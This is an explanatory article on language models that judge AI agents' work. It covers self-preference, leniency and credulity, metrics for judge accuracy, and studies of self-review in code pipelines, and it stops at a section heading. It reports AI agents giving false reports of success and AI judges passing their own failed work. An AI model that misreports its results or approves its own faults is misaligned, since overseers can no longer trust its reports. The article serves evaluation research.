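# Self-preference and leniency in language models that judge the work of AI agents

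## What it means for a language model to judge another agent's work

A language model judge is a language model asked to score, compare, approve or reject work. The work may be a single answer, such as an essay or a short program. Increasingly, it comes from an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools (to search files, run programs or change database records) and reports at the end on what it did. Organizations use judges because agents produce more than people can read, and much of the output has no answer key for a simple program to check it against.

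The usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from early work on chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and human experts choose between chatbots' answers to the same questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper also examined "self-enhancement bias", the possibility that a model judging answers favors its own. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the bias was real. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and later experiments tested for the bias with better controls.

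### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives the task, the work and grading instructions as text, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it sees one answer and gives it a number on a fixed scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it sees one answer and a list of requirements, such as "the reply contains no commas", and marks each as met or not met.

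Pairwise verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it reached the same verdict both ways only 65% of the time. The usual fix is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins each time. A comparison also can't show that both answers are bad, so anyone who needs an approval has to use a score with a pass mark, or a rubric. But with scores, a 7 from one judge model may not mean the same as a 7 from another. A rubric avoids both problems, but somebody must write the requirements, and the judge may never check a requirement that was left out.

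The work itself can mislead the judge in any format. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem independently first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the count fell to 3 of 20.

### What a judge of agents gets to see

Unlike an essay, an agent's work is not all in the text a judge reads, because part of it is in the files the agent edited or the records it changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) separates the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and their results, from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind. If a booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", that message is part of the trajectory, and the outcome is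 whether the database holds a reservation.

Whoever sets up the judge has to choose whether to show it the final report, the whole trajectory, or the changed files and databases. Practice varies widely. Among the judges for phone-operating agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), one receives only the last screenshot and a description of the elements on that screen. Another splits the task into sub-goals and looks for each in a sliding window of screenshots, and a third reads the trajectory as text.

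Whether a judge can detect a fault can depend on how much of the agent's work it sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, ran correct cases through it, and then damaged copies of them with one edit each, for instance by paying a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of damage left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the undamaged originals just as often because the two inputs were identical. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all the faults of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs, though it still missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had inserted into replies. The model was small and old (Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion parameters) and the faults were artificial,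 so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. However, no judge, however capable, can distinguish a faulty run from a correct one if it sees only the request and the reply and both are identical in the two runs.

A judge that sees the trajectory can still reach the wrong verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers. Im then compared the verdicts of a judge that read the transcripts with a check of the final database, and the two agreed on 56.2% of episodes. Noise doesn't explain the gap, since the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. In 11 episodes the agent made a database change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what Im showed it. A stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule that compared whether a change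 was due with whether one had occurred caught all 11.

Judges can also gather evidence themselves. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to search the web, open files, query databases and operate a screen. This raised the judges' F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72, but they still gave many wrong verdicts. F1 combines the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The study tested GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, neither of which is a current model.

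### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose agents have finished 100 refund requests, and a check of the payment records finds that they handled 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. These results are the ground truth, meaning the correct verdicts, determined independently of the judge. A judge then reviews the same 100 cases.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 72 | 8 | 80 |
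| Bad work | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of good work that the judge approves, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of bad work that it rejects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that it approves, here 8 of 20, or 40%. This rate always equals one minus the true negative rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 84%.

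The judge approved eight bad cases and rejected eight good ones. Because these errors offset each other, it approved 80 cases in total, exactly as many as were good, and someone who looked only at the overall pass rate would think it was perfect.

A judge that approves everything would be right about all 80 good cases and wrong about all 20 bad ones. Its accuracy would be 80%, only four points below that of the previous judge, which can tell some bad work from good. If the agents had handled 95 cases correctly, approving everything would score 95%. Reporting the two rates separately reveals the problem, because the true positive rate is 100% and the true negative rate is zero. One of Mohammadi's judges, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, failed in the opposite way, flagging 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean one.

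Subtracting the agreement expected by chance also shows when an accuracy figure is uninformative. Scott's pi does this with the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the approval rate averaged over the judge and the ground truth. For the judge in the table, p is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.68, so pi is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. For the judge that approves everything, p is 0.9, expected agreement is 0.82, and pi is slightly below zero.

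Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used this measure on judges that marked answers to trivia questions, with human verdicts as the ground truth. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Worse judges accepted about as many right answers as better judges did, but rejected far fewer wrong ones. This suggests that weak judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers.

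AUROC is a measure for judges that return a score instead of a yes or no. It is the share of pairs of one good case and one bad case in which the good case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The refund cases contain 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. If the verdicts in the table are treated as scores of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the good case scores higher in 72 × 12 = 864 pairs and ties in 672, so the AUROC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. A judge that approves everything ties every pair and gets 0.5.

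AUROC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so it is useful for comparing judges, but a high AUROC doesn't mean that a judge's approvals can be trusted. For example, a judge that gives every bad case a 7 and every good case a 9 has an AUROC of 1, yet with a pass mark of 6 it approves every case, including the bad ones.

### Three different errors with the same table

A judge can approve bad work for different reasons. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own work higher than equally good work by others. Leniency is a tendency to approve bad work, whoever produced it. A judge can also treat an agent's claim to have finished the task as proof that it did. An untrue claim of this kind is a false success.

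Go back to the 20 bad refunds. Say that two models handled the cases, that one of them is also the judge, and that each model is responsible for ten of the failures. In half of each ten, the agent's report claims that the refund went through as requested. In the other half it claims no such thing. Here are three imaginary judges, with the number of bad cases that each approves:

| Bad cases (5 in each row) | Lenient judge | Self-preferring judge | Credulous judge |
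|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own model, claims success | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge's own model, no claim | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Other model, claims success | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Other model, no claim | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, of 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If each judge also approves 72 of the 80 good cases, all three have the same two-by-two table, and so the same accuracy and the same false acceptance rate of 40%. Only splitting the bad work by author and by claim tells them apart. They also need different remedies. Using a judge from an unrelated developer would deal with the self-preference but might not help with the other two problems. The credulous judge needs to check the payment records.

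This is why Pombal and colleagues measure self-preference by dividing a judge's error rate on its own work by its average error rate on work by models outside its family. They exclude the judge's family because a judge may favor related models too. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the error rates are high, and both the lenient and the credulous judge in the refunds example have a ratio of 1. A judge that passed six of its own ten failures and two of the other model's ten would have a ratio of 3. The ratio doesn't show how high the error rates are, however. A judge that accepts 2% of its own bad work and 1% of everyone else's has a ratio of 2, but most people would still prefer it to the lenient judge for checking the refunds.

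Real judges make all three errors, and the errors overlap in the data. For example, an experiment that doesn't separate false claims from other bad work will count credulity as leniency.

### Where judges approve agents' work now

The clearest case is software, where programmers propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a reviewer examines before anyone merges it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

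AI agents also review agent-written code in public repositories. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found at least one AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 cases, a reviewer was the same product as the author. This is only suggestive evidence of self-preference, because one product may run on several underlying models and a review may consist of comments without any approval. In popular repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 38.62% of agent-written pull requests. Agents were the only reviewers on 58.77% of those reviewed pull requests.

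*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process used by the team behind Anthropic's coding agent. Before a pull request is opened, a second agent reviews the change in a new conversation that doesn't include the exchange that produced the code. Other AI reviewers then look for bugs and security holes, and the change can't be merged until their findings are resolved. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although some parts of the code always require a person's approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the team also relies on ordinary tests, staged releases and quick rollback, so the results can't be credited to the AI reviewers alone.

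OpenAI's *harness engineering* (February 2026) reports that at the company, the coding agent Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises them until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review the result but don't have to.

Outside code review, approval often happens inside a multi-agent system, where a supervisor agent assigns tasks to subordinate agents and decides whether to accept their work. Sometimes software makes that decision without a judge. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, sketch a typical completion check, which passes when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the declaration has held for two rounds. A later component treats the text "tests: pass" as evidence that somebody ran the tests. Their code is schematic and they measured nothing. Still, this completion check would accept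 every false success in the refund example, as long as the agent wrote "COMPLETE".

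## Do models favor their own answers? The 2024 experiments and the 2026 re-test

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges favor their own answers, partly because a model that gives itself a high win rate may simply write good answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) examined self-recognition as one possible cause of such favoritism. They asked whether models can recognize their own writing, and whether the models that recognize it best also favor it most.

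### Recognizing one's own summaries

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized the same 2,000 news articles, 1,000 each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include summaries written by people. Each model then received unlabeled pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. It had to pick the better summary in one task and the one it had written in a separate task. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each choice and averaged it over both orders of the pair. The averaging mattered a great deal because GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

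GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. All three models tested favored their own summaries, most strongly when compared with human ones.

The study had no independent ratings of quality, so its evidence for bias is indirect. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.6 against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged quality the same way, it would give its own summaries 0.4, and the two numbers would add up to 1. The actual sums were above 1, so for at least some articles both models favored their own summaries, and they can't both have been right.

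To test whether self-preference is linked to self-recognition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at spotting their own summaries above 90%. Across the trained and untrained versions, self-preference rose with self-recognition in nearly a straight line. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, followed the same trend. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so better writing doesn't explain the trend.

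Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Both scores come from the same pairs and the same two-way choice. Training made the models more confident in such choices generally, which could have made both scores more extreme. The researchers also note that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it, so the preference may have other causes.

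### Familiar text and familiar opinions

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A text's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates it from tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that favors predictable text would therefore favor its own work even without recognizing it.

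The first experiment compared the judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 42.4%. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, three of which had a slight bias against their own answers.

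The researchers then checked how verdicts varied with perplexity in the six judges they could test. Four responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity was the same, four of the six also showed no clear difference between pairs that included their own answer and pairs that didn't. This is good evidence for the familiarity explanation in those judges, but they were small, early models such as Vicuna and Koala. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

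*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on larger open models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge saw only text by other models, including one from its own family. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable to the judge, token for token. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They describe this as an association, without claiming that predictability causes the preference. The result suggests that familiarity is a large part of family preference, though probably not all of it.

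In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a reader offers a simpler explanation for self-preference. To grade an answer, a judge has to work out its own answer and compare the two. If the same model wrote both, they are more likely to match, including when both are wrong. The same would happen if a person marked their own exam a week later.

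Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran experiments relevant to all three explanations. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of a chosen option and a short justification. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. In those cases, judges more often preferred the answers they also identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

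In the first disguise, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters compared 500 pairs of original and edited answers and found no difference in quality, yet the judges recognized their own answers less often and chose the right answer slightly more often. Kimi K2's accuracy on these cases rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and GLM-4.5-Air's from 60.6% to 63.9%. The same edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, which suggests that the synonyms worked by hiding who wrote the answer rather than by making it worse.

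For the second, more extensive disguise, Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Recognition and self-preference rose instead of falling. The answers now differed only in content, and the judge sided with the option it had chosen itself. Style still had an effect, though. When they attached the judge's style of reasoning to the competitor's correct option, and the competitor's reasoning to the judge's wrong option, the three stronger judges moved toward the correct option.

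So wording and opinion both contribute to self-preference, and disguising an answer can only reduce the effect of wording. Mahbub and Feng point out that removing the rest would mean separating a judge's verdict from its view of what is correct, and that view is the reason for consulting the judge.

### A better model may be right to prefer itself

A model that solves more problems than its competitors should choose its own answers more often, because more of them are correct. The rate at which a judge picks its own answers therefore reflects both bias and skill.

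Awuni and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looks neutral (slightly below zero). But Qwen wrote the best answers of the four and Yi the worst, so the measure mixes bias with answer quality. Comparing how different judges rate the same family's answers gives Qwen and Yi the same bias, 7.6 points each.

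Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using tasks with known answers: competition math (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU), and short programs that either pass their tests or fail (MBPP+). Eleven models judged their own answers against those of the same seven competitors. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers and the more accurately it judged. On math questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.57% of the cases where it chose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues call choosing one's own answer when it is the better one legitimate self-preference.

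In the remaining cases, the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases on math and 73% on MMLU. These figures are compatible with the 96.57% because such cases are rare for a strong model. For example, suppose a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 comparisons, and its competitor has it in the other five. If the judge picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 96% of its verdicts for itself are correct, but it still prefers its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

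Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of a panel of three other models instead. A judge's bias score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave it 54.5%. Its bias score was therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated its own answers relative to the panel. The panel is a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 examples.

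The two studies seem to disagree about how bias changes with model size. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the strongest judges favored their own wrong answers the most. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that bias nearly vanished in large models. It fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Algebra from the 2026 re-test shows how both findings can be true.

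### Splitting the bias in two

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four of these earlier experiments: those of Panickssery and colleagues, of Mahbub and Feng, and of both Chen teams. Altogether they analyzed 37,448 comparisons. In each one, a judge compares its own answer with a competitor's, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own. They define three quantities:

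- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. An ideal judge would vote for itself exactly as often as it deserved to, which is Acc. Subtracting Acc from the overall rate gives the bias:

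Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own worse answer, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own better answer. The two can cancel. The refund judge described earlier approved 90% of good work and 40% of bad work, and 80% of the work was good. With those rates, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. A judge can therefore vote for its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse and still have a measured bias of zero.

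A judge that picks by coin toss has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better only 10% of the time, its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 40 points, even though it has no preference. That is close to the 41.7 points that Chen, Wang and colleagues measured for their smallest model, which they had paired with a far stronger competitor. By contrast, if a strong judge's own answer is better 95% of the time, and it always recognizes when it is, an ILSP of 0.8 produces a bias of only 4 points. The overall bias can therefore shrink as models get larger, even if they more often prefer their own answers when those are worse.

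This is why Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP. But a high ILSP doesn't establish self-preference either, because it counts only questions the judge itself got wrong. The judge may be unable to tell which answer is right, or may accept a plausible mistake regardless of who wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The control holds the question and the competitor's better answer constant and changes the author of the worse one:

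1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than the competitor's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the competitor's.
3. Put that answer in place of the judge's own, and have the judge compare it with the same competitor's answer.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. If several models qualify as stand-ins, use the average of their results.

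In step 3, neither answer is the judge's own, so preference for its own text can't explain why it favors the worse answer. The subtraction leaves the judge's extra preference for its own answer. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

Here are five results from the study's main table. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for a stand-in's worse answer | Difference (points) |
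|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

When Qwen2.5-72B answered an MMLU question incorrectly, it voted for its own answer 62.0% of the time. It also voted for other models' wrong answers to the same questions 42.7% of the time, so about two thirds of the 62.0% is unrelated to authorship. The remaining 19.3 points are evidence of self-preference, and with 50 questions the difference is highly significant.

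On XSUM, however, GPT-4 showed no evidence of self-preference. It voted for its own worse summary 47.2% of the time and for a stand-in's worse summary 70.0% of the time, a difference of -22.8 points. This difference may reflect the quality of the summaries. The stand-ins were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their summaries may have lost to the competitor's by less than GPT-4's did. A judge that detected this would produce the same negative difference, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

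The first row bears out the suspicion about the smallest Qwen model. It voted for a worse answer half the time, whoever wrote it.

### How much of the effect is left

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that weak judging accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In their table, 26 of the 54 combinations of judge and task show no statistically significant self-preference after the correction, and 21 have a corrected figure of zero or below.

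The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 rows, leaving out the four for news summaries. A lay summary on the conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* wrongly describes it as the share of reported instances in which true self-preference is absent. A row that drops below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which raises the average. Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, for instance, contributes 167%. If each such row counted as 100%, the average would be about 85%, which is still a large correction.

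More important, the average includes many small models that had little or no self-preference to begin with, so results for individual models are a better guide to whether a capable judge favors itself. After the correction, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, still showed a significant effect on all three tasks with known answers: 20.0 points on math, 19.3 on MMLU and 10.3 on code. These are 31% to 40% of its original figures. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B kept more than half of its original effect. Larger models also still held on to their own mistakes more firmly than smaller ones, as the earlier work had found.

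The control also casts doubt on a popular remedy, having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges who did this chose their own wrong answers less often. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with the swap and got mixed results. On MMLU, reasoning lowered the corrected figure for Llama 3.3 70B from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but on math it raised the figure for Qwen2.5-14B from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may still make a judge more accurate overall.

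### Weak points of the re-test

The judges were Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The self-preference that remained was strongest in the larger models, so the average across the whole group is a poor estimate for current judges.

Other models decided which answer was better on open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues reused the three-model panel of Chen, Wang and colleagues for general requests, translation and truthfulness, and had GPT-5 label the news summaries. The panel's members agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa values of 0.60 to 0.68 (kappa, like Scott's pi, measures agreement beyond chance). If the panel wrongly marks a judge's answer as inferior, a correct vote for that answer counts as illegitimate. Math, code and multiple-choice questions don't have this problem.

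The matching is imperfect too. One wrong answer can be much worse than another, so a judge may vote for its own because it contains a single slip while the stand-in's is nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar overall success rates (a correlation of 0.85). Stricter ways of matching gave broadly similar results overall, but the choice of method mattered for individual judges. Averaged over math, MMLU and code, the corrected figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 4.4 points with all stand-ins, 13.5 with only those that had given the same wrong answer, and 2.1 with only the two models closest to it in ability.

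The 89.6% also depends partly on whether agreeing with one's own error counts as favoring oneself. Suppose the judge and the stand-in make the same mistake, and the judge votes for the stand-in's answer because it agrees with it. The control treats that vote as weak judging and subtracts it, while Mahbub and Feng would say that the same agreement drives much of self-preference. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the choice between them is a matter of definition.

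### Newer judges

Some evidence from newer models points to a larger effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

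All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates would have been a misleading measure of this effect. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the outside judges also put its answers at about second place on average, so it could have raised them by only about one place. The smaller Qwen model ranked itself above only 18.8% of its competitors, but this was still higher than the outside judges ranked it.

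Random ranking can't produce this pattern. It would place weak answers too high and strong ones too low, whereas here the models that wrote the strongest answers also favored their own. But Ansari and colleagues didn't run the swap control, and physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. The result shows that each judge prefers the kind of answer it writes, but it can't show whether that preference is wrong.

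Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got the opposite result by having models judge work that contained none of their own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections without knowing who had made them. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection half the time, five times the rate of chance.

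Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that barely told the selections apart, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The average self-preference that remained was 0.003 on a seven-point scale. (Telling judges that a selection was their own did raise scores, which is a separate effect.)

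Together, the two studies suggest that blind self-preference depends mostly on how a text is written. The story experiment is also some evidence against the agreement explanation, since each model had picked the elements it considered most useful and might have been expected to approve of them later. But choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions, and an average near zero can result from judges with opposite biases.

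Evidence on agents is limited. *K-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real requests from scientists, and two of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the models tested. It measures self-preference as the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for the other models, minus the same gap in the other judges' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but was markedly less strict with itself. It also ranked a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. The order at the top of the combined results depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

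### Wrong approvals without self-regard

When Qwen2.5-72B chooses between its own answer and another model's on questions like those in MMLU, it picks its own about 62% of the time in cases where its own is wrong and the other is right. Of those 62 percentage points, 42.7 would occur no matter which model wrote the wrong answer, but every one of those verdicts is still wrong.

The team can remove at most the 19.3 points that depend on authorship by hiding the author, disguising the style or bringing in answers from other developers. Reducing the rest requires a judge that is better at the task or has something to check answers against, such as the reference solutions that cut GPT-4's wrong approvals in the math test by Zheng and colleagues.

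Self-review is a bad arrangement even for a judge with no self-preference. When a model reviews its own faulty work, it is judging tasks that it failed. Those are likely to be the tasks on which it is least able to spot a fault, given that Chen, Wei and colleagues found weaker solvers to be weaker judges. A second model may help because it fails at different things, but it will help less where both models make the same mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test this directly, since their control changes the author and keeps the judge.

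In most of these experiments, the judge also had a better answer available and only needed to choose it. A supervisor agent that must accept or reject a single piece of work usually has nothing to compare it with.

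## Grading against a checklist: judges that pass their own failed requirements

A supervisor agent that has only one piece of work to judge can check it against a list of requirements. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persists even when the requirements are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains a comma. Checking such requirements should leave less room for favoritism than choosing the better of two essays, because each one has a definite answer.

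Twelve models served as both authors and judges: GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. (Newer models have since replaced most of these.) Each judge graded the work of all twelve on three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as "no commas".
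- LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Each test counts as one requirement, and the judge has to say whether the program meets it.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 requirements written by people. Some concern accuracy, while others concern subjective matters such as tone.

On the first two benchmarks, running the checker or the tests gives the ground truth. The judge has to decide by reading, so it can misjudge even an objective requirement.

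The reported ratio, described earlier, is a judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures divided by its average rate on unrelated models' failures. Each unrelated model counts equally in that average, however many failures it has.

### A ratio of 20 with 97% accuracy

GPT-5's programs failed 337 of the LiveCodeBench tests. As a judge, GPT-5 approved 128 of those failures, or 38%. It approved an average of 1.9% of the failures by unrelated models, so the ratio between the two rates is 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 25. Yet 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, the highest accuracy of the twelve judges.

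A judge can be accurate overall and still be much more lenient toward its own programs. In an invented example, a judge checks 1,000 tests on its own programs and 1,000 on another model's. Its own programs fail 20 tests, and it approves 8 of those failures (40%). The other model's programs fail 200, and it approves 4 (2%). The first rate is 20 times the second, but the judge gives only 12 wrong approvals in 2,000 verdicts. Even if it also wrongly rejects 48 passing tests, it is right 97% of the time.

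A dozen wrong approvals hardly matter to someone ranking the two models, but they matter much more to someone who relies on the judge to catch faults in its own code, because it misses 40% of those faults.

Here are six of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures approved | Unrelated models' failures approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
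| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve had a ratio significantly above 1. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a good judge. Llama 4 Maverick approved its own failures at twice the rate that GPT-5 approved its own, and its ratio was only 1.3 because it approved most other failures too. Qwen 3 235B rarely approved bad work by any model, but its accuracy was 65%, so it must have rejected a lot of good work.

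### Are a strong model's failures harder to spot?

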